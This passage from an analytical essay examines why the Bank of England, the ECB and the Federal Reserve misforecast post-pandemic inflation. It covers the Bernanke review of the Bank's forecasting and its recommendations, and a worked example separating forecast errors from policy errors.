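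Parity with these benchmarks shows that forecasting was hard, but not that nobody could have done better. The comparison with COMPASS is also awkward because staff used the 2025 version, which treats energy in more detail than the version they had in 2021. Outside research is mixed. Laura Coroneo's *Forecasting for monetary policy* finds that the Bank consistently beat simple models but did not systematically beat outside forecasters, except one year ahead. Abiry and colleagues also cite work by Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry, who concluded that a method for spotting breaks in trends as they happen could have beaten the Bank's forecasts after the pandemic. Researchers who choose a method after the event have an advantage, but this is some evidence that the Bank could have avoided part of the error.

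The Bank's two-year-ahead inflation forecasts were on average 1.6 percentage points too low over 2015–25, entirely because of the years after the pandemic. In 2022–25 the average shortfall was 3.9 points, the same as the autoregressive model's. Staff point out that a run of shocks in one direction will make even a sound forecaster look biased. That explanation works less well for unemployment, which the Bank overpredicted on average at every horizon. Its evaluation office had reported the same pattern in 2015.

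The output, wage and unemployment forecasts each failed several efficiency tests. The inflation forecasts mostly passed, but failed the straight-line test at three years. Kanngiesser and Willems's method suggested that the Bank had understated how much wage growth and low unemployment raise inflation, and may also have understated how strongly and quickly interest rates lower it. Staff treat these results as indicative because they vary with the sample period and the treatment of outliers.

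### What caused the miss

In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return towards 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. Abiry and colleagues replaced the forecast's assumptions with the actual values in COMPASS, the Bank's forecasting model, and split the error as follows. The figures in the two rows marked with an asterisk were calculated by subtraction.

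| Source of the error | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | +3.9 |
| Other world prices | +1.9 |
| Weaker pound | +0.4 |
| Other assumptions, net* | −0.5 |
| All assumptions | +5.7 |
| Remainder* | +2.5 |

The assumed gas price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual one. In *Central reservations*, a 2026 speech, Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's policy committee, calls conditional forecasts "what-if" exercises and notes that they will miss when their assumptions fail. This is fair for energy, since the Bank took its starting point from market prices. It is less convincing for world prices, because the Bank's own staff produce the international outlook that the British forecast takes as given. They repeatedly revised their forecast of global export prices upwards during 2021 and 2022. Most of the 1.9 points is therefore indirectly the Bank's own forecast error.

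The January report attributes nearly 1 point of the peak error to global export prices, using the Bank's standard estimate of their effect on British prices. It attributes another 2 points to those prices feeding through faster and more fully than usual. With those 2 points included, energy and other global factors account for most of the 8.2 points. But underestimating the effect of export prices was a model error, even though the cause lay abroad. The error may have been excusable, since shortages had hit nearly every firm at once. The Bank of England's *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*, an account of a 2026 meeting where outsiders discussed this breakdown, lists a misspecified model among the possible reasons for the unexplained share.

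Energy prices cannot explain the forecast errors after inflation peaked. Two-year-ahead forecasts published since August 2021 were too low by nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Wholesale energy prices had by then fallen faster than staff assumed in many of those forecasts, which should have pushed inflation below forecast. Staff attributed much of the gap to second-round effects, in which higher prices raise wage demands and higher wages raise prices again. These effects added nearly 1 point to inflation in late 2023, as estimated using one model. They matter more for policy than the energy errors because a rate decision can still affect inflation two years away.

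The Bank had already acted on several of the lessons that staff drew. It had rebuilt the treatment of energy in COMPASS, assumed that interest rates take effect faster in the tools it uses to compare policies, and begun checking the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. It now uses scenarios more systematically. Staff said the main areas still needing work were the labour market and the way wages and prices push each other up. They also published their code and data so outsiders can rerun the tests, which is useful because the Bank was reviewing its own work.

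The report also rightly cautions that its findings do not imply that policymakers set interest rates incorrectly, given the information they had. The findings do not imply that policymakers set rates correctly either, because staff tested forecasts, not decisions.

### The ECB's analyses of its own errors

Eurosystem staff, from the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, reached a similar result earlier and over a shorter horizon. Their December 2021 projection of inflation in the following quarter was off by 2.0 percentage points, their largest one-quarter-ahead error since the projections began in 1998. Chahad and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of recent errors, on average, to the conditioning assumptions, chiefly energy prices.

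Their method probably makes the model look better than it was. For oil, they multiplied the error in the price forecast by its estimated effect on inflation. For the direct effect of gas and electricity, they counted all of the error in energy inflation that oil and the exchange rate could not explain. The share attributed to energy therefore includes any misjudgement of how fast suppliers would pass wholesale prices on to households. Such misjudgements were likely, because wholesale electricity prices reached consumers almost at once in some countries, whereas this had historically taken three to twelve months.

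The energy share then fell. In *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023) found that the assumptions left half of the total error unexplained in the third quarter of 2022 and almost all of it in the fourth. The total error was back within its pre-pandemic range by the fourth quarter, however, so the unexplained error was small even though its share was large.

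Another ECB (2024) analysis used models with a separate role for gas. Even with perfect foresight of oil and gas prices, these models would have significantly underpredicted energy inflation in 2022 and strongly overpredicted it in early 2023. ECB staff suggest that complicated household tariffs and government price caps were probably responsible. Wrong oil assumptions typically explained about 90% of the one-quarter-ahead error in energy inflation before the pandemic, and about 40% from 2020 to 2023.

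### When a forecast error becomes a policy error

To call a decision worse than another, a reviewer needs a measure of harm. Economists often use a loss function that adds up squared misses:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(u − u*)²

Here π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, u is unemployment, u* is the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up, and λ is the weight on unemployment. Because misses are squared, one miss of 4 points counts as much as sixteen misses of 1 point.

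In a hypothetical economy with λ = 1 and unemployment at u*, raising the interest rate by one point lowers inflation two years later by one point and raises unemployment by half a point. If inflation would exceed the target by g points without a rate change, a rise of r points gives a loss of (g − r)² + (½r)², which is smallest when r = 0.8g. The committee does not know g, but because losses are squared, it should use the probability-weighted average of the possible values. The spread around that average adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the committee does.

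The table shows four committees in this economy. Each figure for the gap is a value of g.

| Committee | Gap the evidence implied | Gap it forecast | Gap that occurred | Rise it chose | Loss | Policy error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 27.2 | No |
| Timid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Inattentive | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Fortunate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |

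The unlucky committee made the largest forecast error and suffered the largest loss, yet it chose the best rise the evidence supported. With foresight, it would have raised rates by 4.8 points and cut its loss by 20 units, to 7.2. The timid committee forecast perfectly but did not act on its forecast. The inattentive committee missed evidence that justified a rise of 2.4 points, so its forecast error led to a policy error. The fortunate committee missed the same evidence, but inflation happened to match its forecast, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy and outcomes would rate it the best of the four.

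A correct forecast of the most likely outcome can also lead to a policy error. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gap will be 1 and a 20% chance that it will be 6. The most likely gap is 1, but the average is 2, so the best rise is 1.6 points. A committee that raised rates by 0.8 points because 1 was the most likely gap would have raised them too little. The Bank of England's central forecasts since the early 2000s have shown the most likely outcome, although Abiry and colleagues say the difference from the average is usually small. By this arithmetic, the upside risks that most FOMC participants saw in December 2021 justified setting rates higher than the headline forecast implied.

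The verdict also depends on λ. If λ is 4 instead of 1, the best rise falls from 0.8g to 0.5g, and a committee that seemed too cautious may seem reasonable. An inflation target does not determine λ. Bank of England staff acknowledge that after a supply shock policymakers may have to choose between returning inflation to target quickly and keeping the economy stable. A reviewer who finds a policy error has therefore made a judgement about priorities as well as economics, and should state it. Estimating g is harder still, because economists cannot observe what inflation would have been without the rise and must simulate it.

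Judging decisions by the information available also requires using the data as they stood at the time. Since August 2021, the Bank's estimates of output growth over the year to the current quarter have on average matched the first official figures but been 0.9 percentage points below the revised ones. A reviewer using today's statistics would blame the committee for missing growth that the official data did not yet show.

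What a committee should have known is more open to dispute. In August 2021, the Bank assumed that gas prices, already rising fast, would soon level off. A different convention would not have made the forecast accurate. Chahad and colleagues calculated that the choice between futures prices and a constant oil price made little difference compared with the size of the errors. But the convention applied only to the forecast, and the committee could still have considered what to do if gas prices kept rising. As the 80–20 example shows, even a modest chance of a large shock can change the best decision.

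How far the war excuses a policy decision also depends on the meeting. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but euro area wholesale gas already cost 540% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The Bank's forecast for inflation in the fourth quarter of 2022 was 3.4% in November 2021, 5.8% in February 2022, 10.2% in May and 13.1% in August. Actual inflation was 10.8%. A reviewer can reasonably excuse the August 2021 decision because the war was still six months away. The war is a weaker excuse for holding rates in November 2021, when much of the rise in gas prices had already happened.

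## The Bernanke review of forecasting at the Bank of England

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which questions Bank of England officials in public, wanted an independent review of how inflation in Britain had risen so high. It wrote to the chair of the Court, the Bank's governing board, to ask for one. *Oral evidence* (Treasury Committee, 2024) is the record of the hearing at which MPs questioned Ben Bernanke about his findings. In it, Harriett Baldwin, who chaired the committee, said it had acted because inflation had been so painful for MPs' constituents.

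The Court commissioned the review in May 2023 and chose Bernanke, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2022, to lead it. It asked him about forecasting but not about interest-rate decisions, which limited what MPs could learn from him.

### How Bernanke worked

The Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, an internal unit that assesses the Bank's work, helped Bernanke carry out about 60 interviews, led case studies of past forecasts and did much of the work of comparing the Bank with six other central banks. He spoke to every serving member of the policy committee and some former ones, as well as to staff, journalists, investors, rival forecasters and trade union economists.

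Bernanke spent three weeks at the Bank before the interest-rate decision of 2 November 2023 and sat in on the meetings leading up to it. A forecast round begins five or six weeks before the decision, when the statistics office publishes the quarterly national accounts. Staff update the previous forecast, settling their estimates for the current and next quarters early on and making the longer forecast agree with them. Committee members then meet with the staff several times to question the draft and add their own judgements. About a week before the decision, they approve the result as their "best collective judgement". Bernanke noted in his published review that nobody has defined this phrase.

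Bernanke did not ask for transcripts of earlier meetings, which the committee keeps private for eight years, and he told MPs that he had been able to see everything he wanted. Observing the November 2023 round from the inside gave him good evidence of how staff build a forecast, probably better than a transcript would have, but weak evidence about 2021. By the time of that round, Bank Rate had reached its peak of 5.25%, inflation was falling, and the committee already knew that the surge had not passed quickly. He would have needed the transcripts to find out what members had argued two years earlier, when they left rates unchanged although gas prices had already soared.

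Bernanke was an outsider, but the Bank of England commissioned his report and supplied most of the people who helped him. The Bank had more influence over the questions he addressed than over his findings, which are so critical of its software and models that it is unlikely anyone softened them.

### The forecasting record

Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with those of other central banks and with the average of a large panel of outside forecasters, compiled by Consensus Economics. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of inflation forecasts made one year ahead.

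| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Outside forecasters of British inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

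The fairest comparison is with outside forecasters, who were predicting the same inflation rate for the same economy. Their one-year-ahead errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank's, so both were wrong at the same times and by similar amounts. The central banks are harder to rank, because gas prices affected Britain and the euro area more than the United States and each measures inflation differently.

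The Bank's output forecasts were the least accurate of the five central banks that Bernanke could compare in the first year of the pandemic, with an error of 12.95 points against 4.44 to 7.23 for the others. British output also swung more than most. From mid-2021 the Bank's output forecasts ranked third of the five. Bernanke concluded that there was "little basis for singling out the Bank from its peers for criticism".

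The figures support the comparison with other central banks, but they cannot show whether the whole profession forecast badly. Bernanke allowed for that possibility, writing that to the extent that poor methods or analysis caused the misses, they were weaknesses of central banks in general. He told MPs that central banks had made a "collective mistake" in expecting firms to repair their supply chains quickly.

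### Old software and a model that expected 2%

Bernanke's most serious criticism was of the staff's tools. The Bank's database held several million series, but the software for accessing it was badly outdated, and staff needed extra programs and steps just to find a series or draw a chart. They often moved the output of one model into another by hand. Years of makeshift repairs had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to rerun a forecast with one assumption changed. Bernanke told MPs that Federal Reserve staff will produce a dozen such variations "without blinking an eye".

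COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, also had problems. It contains 18 observable variables and assumes that households and firms plan ahead sensibly while wages and prices adjust slowly. It also assumes that people's long-run expectation of inflation stays at 2% whatever happens, so inflation eventually returns to target in every simulation.

A much simpler invented model shows how much this assumption can do. Suppose that

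next year's inflation = ½ × this year's inflation + ½ × expected inflation

and that inflation is now 10%. If people always expect 2%, inflation falls to 6%, then 4%, then 3%, although the central bank has done nothing. If people expect this year's rate to continue, it stays at 10%. If their expectation lies halfway between 2% and this year's rate, inflation falls to 8%, 6.5% and 5.4%. A committee that looked only at the first of these forecasts would see little reason to raise rates.

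It is uncertain whether the assumption misled the committee in 2021. Bernanke told MPs that COMPASS would have reinforced the belief that inflation would pass but was not the source of it, and that he did not know how seriously members took the model's prediction. Staff had largely stopped relying on COMPASS. They told him that they used it mainly to check that the parts of the forecast added up, and they worked out the effects of interest rates with other models. This weakens the charge that a faulty model drove policy, but it also means that the forecast depended more on judgement, which critics can test less easily than an equation.

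Judgements accumulated because staff began each forecast from the last one and the committee added new adjustments to its old ones. Bernanke called this incrementalism. Small changes are usually right, since the economy does not change sharply every quarter. But if the forecast starts from a mistaken picture of the economy, each update carries the mistake forward, and an adjustment that makes the numbers look reasonable may hide a fault in the model.

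Bernanke proposed using forecast errors as a test for groupthink. Groupthink was probably not to blame if the errors came mostly from unpredictable events, such as a jump in energy prices, but if they came from repeated failures to correct models or judgements, the Bank needed to listen to other views. The Bank's evaluation report of January 2026 documented errors that persisted after energy prices fell, which suggests repeated failures of this kind. But outside forecasters did no better, so if there was groupthink, it extended well beyond the Bank.

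### Assumptions that the committee did not share

Bernanke found that some of the Bank's conditioning assumptions had led it to publish forecasts that its own committee almost certainly did not believe. The two that caused the most trouble were that interest rates would follow market expectations and that the government would keep to its announced tax and spending plans. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, would end on schedule. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did. In August 2022 the Bank forecast very high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing about household energy bills. In November 2022 it forecast another long recession, largely because markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did.

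The Bank's forecasts assume announced government plans because assuming a policy that ministers had not announced might seem to endorse or reveal it. Bernanke told MPs that he had met a great deal of anxiety on this point, including from the Treasury's representative at the committee's meetings. But the public hears "the Bank forecasts a recession" without the condition, and holds the Bank to a prediction that nobody there quite made. Officials can also avoid accountability by blaming a conditioning assumption for a forecast that they did believe. Bernanke noted that assumptions about interest rates and energy prices had arguably caused the large forecast errors of 2021, and that it was not clear policymakers had disagreed with those assumptions at the time.

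Bernanke also criticised the Bank's fan charts, which have used shaded bands to show the uncertainty of its forecasts since the 1990s. Staff set the width of the bands from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee could then widen or narrow the fan, or tilt it to show that inflation was more likely to be above the main forecast than below it. Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these adjustments, and told MPs that the committee made them by "sheer guesswork, frankly". Journalists he interviewed rarely used the charts.

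### The recommendations

Bernanke made 12 recommendations, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Recommendations | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools | 1–4 | Finish modernising the data software; assign more staff to maintaining models; replace or overhaul COMPASS; model energy, housing, finance and wages in more detail, and let long-run inflation expectations move |
| Better support for decisions | 5–7 | Analyse forecast errors regularly and question old judgements; reward staff who build up expertise; prepare scenarios in every forecast round |
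| Clearer communication | 8–11 | Publish some of those scenarios; give the central forecast less prominence; shorten the summary of each decision; abolish fan charts |
| Order of work | 12 | Repair the tools first, with extra resources, and change communication cautiously |

The sixth recommendation came partly from a staff survey. Employees in the forecasting areas had spent an average of about three years in their current role, and many believed that changing jobs was the surest way to promotion. Of those with doctorates, 45% spent a moderate or substantial amount of time on the forecast, compared with 73% of the rest.

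Scenarios connect most of the recommendations. Bernanke argued, following the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, that a committee cannot decide what to do from a single forecast. If inflation is heading for 4%, rates probably need to rise, but the forecast does not show by how much. To choose, the committee needs to see what would happen to inflation and unemployment if it raised rates by half a point, one point or two. Scenarios can also show what would happen if energy prices jumped or if wages responded more strongly to prices than staff believed. Staff can also use them afterwards to break a forecast error into its sources, as Bank staff later did for 2022.

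The comparison of different interest rates would be the most useful of these scenarios for a parliament. If the committee published it, a later reviewer could see which options the committee had rejected and what it had expected each to do, which is much of what a reviewer needs to identify a policy error. However, Bernanke let the committee choose which scenarios to publish, and thought it might reasonably withhold one that sent the wrong signal.

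Bernanke did not recommend that the committee publish its own forecast of interest rates, as the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand do. With such a forecast, the committee would no longer have to rely on market assumptions it does not share, and investors would know where it expected policy to go. But Britain's committee has nine independent members, four of them from outside the Bank, who might not agree on a path early enough for staff to use it. A committee would also sometimes rather not give guidance. Bernanke told MPs that the case was not "a slam dunk" and that he would be disappointed if the Bank did not look at it seriously within a couple of years.

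### Arguments over fan charts and interest-rate paths

Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects 28 responses from economists who follow the Bank, several of them former members of its policy committee or staff. Most contributors wanted better software and models, but they disagreed about what the Bank should publish.

Richard Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, objected to losing the average forecast. The Bank calculated it from the tilt of the fan chart, and Bernanke wanted to drop both the chart and the average. As the earlier 80–20 example showed, the average can justify a much larger rate rise than the most likely outcome does. If the committee says only that risks lie "to the upside", outsiders know that the rise should be larger but not by how much. Bernanke answers that the published average was a guess presented as a calculation. Barwell wants the Bank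 to put more work into the guess, because having to produce a number makes members think about what matters. Barwell has the better argument on accountability, since MPs can question the committee more easily about a number than about a phrase like "to the upside".

David Aikman of King's College London, a former Bank economist, pointed out that outsiders can check fan charts against outcomes. Over 40 quarters, about four outcomes should fall outside the 90% band. If 15 do, the committee was overconfident. The check needs a long record because neighbouring forecasts tend to miss together. He saw no equivalent for scenarios. A committee that publishes a scenario with higher oil prices is not predicting that oil prices will rise, so later outcomes cannot prove it wrong.

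Charles Goodhart thought the criticism of fan charts slightly unfair, because there are so many possible scenarios that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than tilting a fan chart. He had sometimes considered publishing an even number of scenarios with no central one, so that politicians and the press would have to think about the odds themselves, but he expected "a howl of rage". Kate Barker, who sat on the policy committee from 2001 to 2010, largely accepted that the charts were outdated. She and her colleagues had widened them in the financial crisis to show greater uncertainty, and during her term it never seemed the right moment to say that the committee was less uncertain.

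Commentators also disagreed about whether the Bank should publish its own interest-rate path. Goodhart supported Bernanke's caution because he expected the public to focus even more on a central forecast that included the committee's own plans. Chris Giles, economics commentator at the Financial Times, thought Bernanke had made his report inconsequential by avoiding the question. Giles argued that, by Bernanke's own account, central banks that publish a path do not find that markets treat it as a promise. Barwell doubted that the Bank could maintain a middle position for long. He wrote that once it publishes interest-rate paths for scenarios it thinks unlikely, it will be hard to justify withholding the path for the one it thinks most likely.

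### What Bernanke could not judge

The terms of reference called for a forward-looking review "rather than an ex-post review of policy decisions". Baldwin asked Bernanke whether his recommendations, had they been in place, could have spared Britain what it had just been through. He replied that significant inflation was inevitable. He could not usefully say whether the Monetary Policy Committee could have done better given what it knew at the time, and that question had not been part of his remit. Danny Kruger received much the same answer when he asked which central bank had responded best to the pandemic and the war. So did Stephen Hammond when he asked whether the Bank's forecasting had kept it from realising that the inflation was more than temporary, though Bernanke added that he doubted the model would have been of massive help.

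The argument that reviews provide accountability fails in Britain at its fourth premise, that the terms of reference cover the decisions themselves. However good the review was on other matters, it could not hold the policy committee to account for its interest-rate decisions. MPs had specific doubts about these. Baldwin rejected the suggestion that the lessons were clear only in hindsight, because people had voiced concern about inflation at the time. John Baron pointed out that a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, inflation was about 6% and Bank Rate only 0.5%. A reviewer with the transcripts and a model might have tested whether an earlier rise would have helped, and Bernanke had the expertise to do so, but nobody had asked him to.

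Bernanke's report nevertheless comes close to a verdict on the Bank's interest rate decisions. It includes a short comparison of interest rates, which he called illustrative and "without normative implications". The Bank began raising rates after the central banks of New Zealand and Norway but before those of Canada, the United States, Sweden and the euro area. He described this similar response as consistent with his finding that the Bank had forecast about as well as its peers. Readers could easily take that as clearing the Bank, but he told MPs that its peers had made the same misjudgement. In its response, the Bank of England (2024) repeated the finding that its forecasts had been about as accurate as those of other central banks and British firms.

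The narrow remit has a reasonable defence. Bernanke told MPs that a review needs to focus on what its commissioners want to examine. Forecast errors are also much easier to establish than policy errors. Staff admitted to Bernanke that they hardly used their main model, and they might have been more guarded with someone who was deciding whether their superiors had set rates wrongly. Members of the policy committee also already answer individually to Parliament for their votes.

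That last point is weaker than it seems, because the case for expert review began with legislators' difficulty in judging monetary policy unaided. At the end of the hearing, Bernanke said that Britain lacked a review focused more on policy and its framework. An anonymous economist, whom Aikman and Barwell describe as distinguished, objected more bluntly that inflation had jumped because of judgements about the state of the economy and the effect of the Bank's bond purchases, and that those judgements would have driven policy however the Bank presented its forecasts.

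Bernanke's remit does not explain why he did not establish who had let the Bank's forecasting tools decay, since those tools were central to his subject. He told MPs that he did not really know how some of the problems had arisen, and suggested that staff had been too busy with the crisis to maintain the tools. Many contributors to the Aikman and Barwell collection thought this was the obvious question. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, the Oxford economists who had already written about the Bank's energy forecasts, asked "What was the Bank thinking (and doing)" that it needed such basic advice. Barker was surprised that problems she had known in 2010, such as an unwieldy process and overstretched staff, remained, so the crisis is an incomplete explanation.

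The Court is responsible for the Bank's resources, and in the Bank of England response it says that it will "continue to ensure" that they are sufficient to carry out monetary policy. The Court's own oversight was therefore also in doubt, but the review it commissioned did not examine that oversight. This matters even if nobody acted in bad faith, because a governing board that wants better forecasts is more likely to ask how to improve the forecasting system than why the board itself failed to notice that the system was failing.

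Aikman suggested a remedy that does not depend on the Court. The Treasury Committee would appoint a standing panel of technical experts to inspect the Bank's models and data regularly. The panel could request scenarios and have the results published. He argued that MPs scrutinise the forecasts but hardly anyone outside the Bank examines how staff produce them. The panel would answer the objection that legislators cannot judge the subject alone, and it would report to the committee that questions the Bank. Its remit would still cover only the Bank's forecasting tools, not policymakers' votes.

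### The Stockton review of 2012

In 2012 David Stockton, a former head of research at the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Monetary Policy Committee's forecasting and judged the process fundamentally sound. The Bank's evaluation office assessed the forecasts again in 2015, so Bernanke's review was the third in 12 years.

Stockton offered the Bank "options" to choose from. In response, the Bank introduced alternative forecasts around its central one, publishing one on lower oil prices in February 2015 and another on labour supply that May. The practice then lapsed until late 2021, when the Bank returned to scenarios to illustrate the risks from energy prices and persistent inflation. Stockton had also raised the problem of staff moving between divisions to win promotion. At the Treasury Committee hearing, Samantha Dixon asked Bernanke why the Bank had not dealt with it, and he did not know.

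Bernanke's verdict was much more critical than Stockton's, but the two do not necessarily conflict. The Bank described its COMPASS model in a working paper only in 2013, so most of the decline Bernanke found, at least in the model, came after Stockton's review. That favourable review may even have made maintenance seem less urgent, though no evidence shows that it did. Bernanke told MPs that he had tried to be as clear as possible where he saw a clear need, and had linked his proposals so that the Bank would have to treat them as a package. For example, staff cannot produce many scenarios without better software, and the committee cannot give less emphasis to its central forecast until it has scenarios to present alongside it.

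The experience after 2012 gives reason to doubt that published recommendations change much unless somebody later checks on them. Neither Parliament nor the Court seems to have pressed the Bank hard enough on Stockton's options to keep the scenarios going, and they returned only after the worst inflation in four decades.

### What the Bank has changed

On the day it published the review, the Bank welcomed all 12 recommendations and said it was "committed to action" on them. Baldwin noted that this was not quite a promise to implement them. The Bank said it would consider whether scenarios were an adequate substitute for fan charts, and it had not decided whether to rebuild COMPASS or adopt a different type of model. It also partly defended its old approach, arguing that when shocks are small, using one forecast both to guide the decision and to explain it to the public keeps communication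 simple. Bernanke had worried about this combination because a committee that settles the forecast and the decision together may be choosing a forecast to justify what it already wants to do.

The resulting reform programme covered data and models, the study of forecast errors, the role of the central forecast, the use of staff research, communication and staff careers. The Bank planned to introduce changes in packages and promised a public update by the end of 2024. Bernanke told MPs that the Bank could almost immediately use more scenarios and give the forecast less prominence, but that overhauling the model would take about a year. Barwell expected a replacement for COMPASS to take many years.

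By 2026 the Bank had made the most progress on the fifth recommendation, the regular study of forecast errors, through its January evaluation report. It was also using scenarios more systematically in the Monetary Policy Report. Progress on models was slower. Staff had repaired COMPASS but not replaced it, and the modelling of the link between wages and prices, which Bernanke had listed as essential in 2024, still needed work.

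How far scenarios should replace the central forecast is still disputed. Alan Taylor defended the central forecast in a June 2026 speech, and a miss caused by a failed assumption is a poor reason to abandon it. The energy price scenarios that the Bank published in 2026 drew criticism, and Aikman, Barwell and Goodhart had foreseen the difficulties with scenarios two years earlier. Readers need to know why the committee picked these scenarios, how likely it thinks each one is and how it would change interest rates in each. Without that information, MPs assessing in 2028 whether the committee judged the 2026 energy shock well will have several scenarios to compare with the outcome, but no single forecast against which to judge its members.

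## The Federal Reserve's reviews of its own strategy

The Federal Reserve reviewed its own strategy statement, whereas the Bank of England asked an outsider to examine its forecasting. Since 2012 the FOMC has published a short Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy, which sets out how the committee interprets the goals Congress gave it and what it will do when they conflict. In a framework review, the committee asks whether that strategy still suits the economy. This is a separate question from whether it should have raised interest rates in the summer of 2021, because a committee can make bad decisions under a good strategy or good decisions under a bad one.

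In the United States the two questions are hard to separate. The FOMC adopted a new strategy in August 2020, a few months before inflation surged, and some economists think the strategy is partly why the committee kept its policy rate near zero until March 2022.

### The strategy of August 2020

For seven years after late 2008, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate at its floor of about zero, and inflation mostly ran below 2%. Powell (2025) described the danger officials saw in this in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, a speech he gave as the Federal Reserve's chair. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If the rate is zero and people expect 2% inflation, the real rate is −2%. If a weak economy lowers expected inflation to 1%, the real rate rises to −1% just when borrowers need it to fall, and the central bank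 can't cut its rate to offset the rise.

The FOMC's remedy was to promise to make up for periods of low inflation, a strategy it called flexible average inflation targeting. After inflation had been persistently below 2%, the committee would probably aim for inflation "moderately above 2 percent for some time". People who trusted this promise would keep expecting inflation to average 2%, even in a slump.

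The committee never said over what period it would average inflation. Suppose inflation had run at 1.5% a year, roughly the US rate in the 2010s. Prices would then have fallen 2.5 points short of where steady 2% inflation would have put them over five years, and 4 points short over eight. In December 2021 officials expected inflation of 5.3% for that year, which would make up 3.3 points, enough to cover the five-year shortfall but not the eight-year one. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* reports that Brian Sack and William English, two former Federal Reserve staff economists, complained about this vagueness in 2024.

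The committee also said it would now respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, rather than "deviations" from it. If the committee thinks the economy can sustain 4% unemployment, responding to deviations gives it a reason to raise rates when unemployment falls to 3.5%, even if inflation is still low, whereas responding only to shortfalls means waiting until inflation appears. Officials were thinking of the late 2010s, when employment stayed above mainstream estimates of its maximum for a long time and inflation still ran below 2%.

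Within weeks the FOMC turned the strategy into promises. In September 2020 it said it expected to keep its policy rate near zero until employment had reached its maximum, and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. In December 2020 it added that it would keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. Such promises, known as forward guidance, are one of the few tools left when rates are near zero, because a believable promise of low rates over the next few years lowers the cost of a five-year loan today. But people will believe the promise only if they expect the committee to keep it after it becomes inconvenient, as it did in 2021.

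### The argument over the delay

American inflation passed 2% in March 2021, a year before the first rate rise. Gauti Eggertsson of Brown University and Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2023 that the new strategy and the promises made under it had delayed the response. Christina and David Romer, economists at Berkeley, also concluded in 2024 that the strategy had contributed to the delay. In a June 2026 study, the Romers wrote that the experience of 2021 strengthens the view that forward guidance "can be a barrier to reacting quickly to changed conditions". Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair in May 2026, quotes them with approval in *In Our Time* (2026) and adds that the guidance of 2021 "might well have slowed the policy response". Warsh is not a neutral observer, because he has disliked forward guidance for years.

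The FOMC's own statements support the critics on one point. In December 2021 the committee noted that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time, and so treated its inflation condition for raising rates as met. But it still expected to hold the rate near zero until employment reached its maximum. Inflation was then above 5% and unemployment about 4%. The committee also wanted to stop buying bonds before it raised rates, and it had begun to slow its purchases only in November. They ended in March 2022, the month of the first rise. To raise rates earlier, the committee would have had to stop the purchases abruptly or tighten policy with higher rates while still easing it with bond purchases.

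The averaging clause probably mattered less. Powell says the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot "had proved irrelevant" because the inflation that arrived was neither, and the committee's statement of December 2021 is consistent with that. The word "shortfalls" could not have made much difference by itself during 2021 either. Unemployment was above 4%, the FOMC's own estimate of the sustainable rate, until December, and when employment is below its maximum a shortfall and a deviation are the same thing. The strategy did reduce the committee's willingness to act early. The old approach allowed it to raise rates while unemployment was still falling towards 4%, and the promise of September 2020 ruled that out.

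*A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review of Its Monetary Policy* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) summarises Federal Reserve staff simulations of the strategy. A central bank that mechanically responds only to employment shortfalls hits the interest-rate floor less often than one that responds to deviations in either direction, but has modestly higher inflation. The difference in inflation is larger when supply is short, because inflation can then climb rapidly. The staff advise a central bank with such a strategy to respond forcefully to the first signs of rapidly rising inflation, which the FOMC arguably did not do in 2021.

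Leduc and colleagues nonetheless defend the strategy, writing that nothing in it prevented the committee from responding forcefully, as its later actions "amply demonstrated". That is true, but the critics say the strategy slowed the response, not that it prevented one. The rate rises in 2022 do not show that the strategy had no influence in 2021.

The staff's international comparison is better evidence. Inflation surged in most advanced and emerging economies, whatever strategy their central banks followed, which suggests that the American strategy was not the main cause of American inflation. The comparison is less informative about the timing of the first rate rise. New Zealand and Britain, whose central banks had no make-up strategy, raised rates before the Federal Reserve. The ECB raised rates later, but the strategy it adopted in 2021 also allowed inflation to run moderately above target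 for a while after a period with interest rates at their lower bound.

### Whether mistaken forecasts explain it

Powell's explanation is that officials, like nearly everyone else, expected inflation to subside quickly without sharply higher interest rates. He supports this with December 2021 forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of private economists and from the primary dealers, the large financial firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve.

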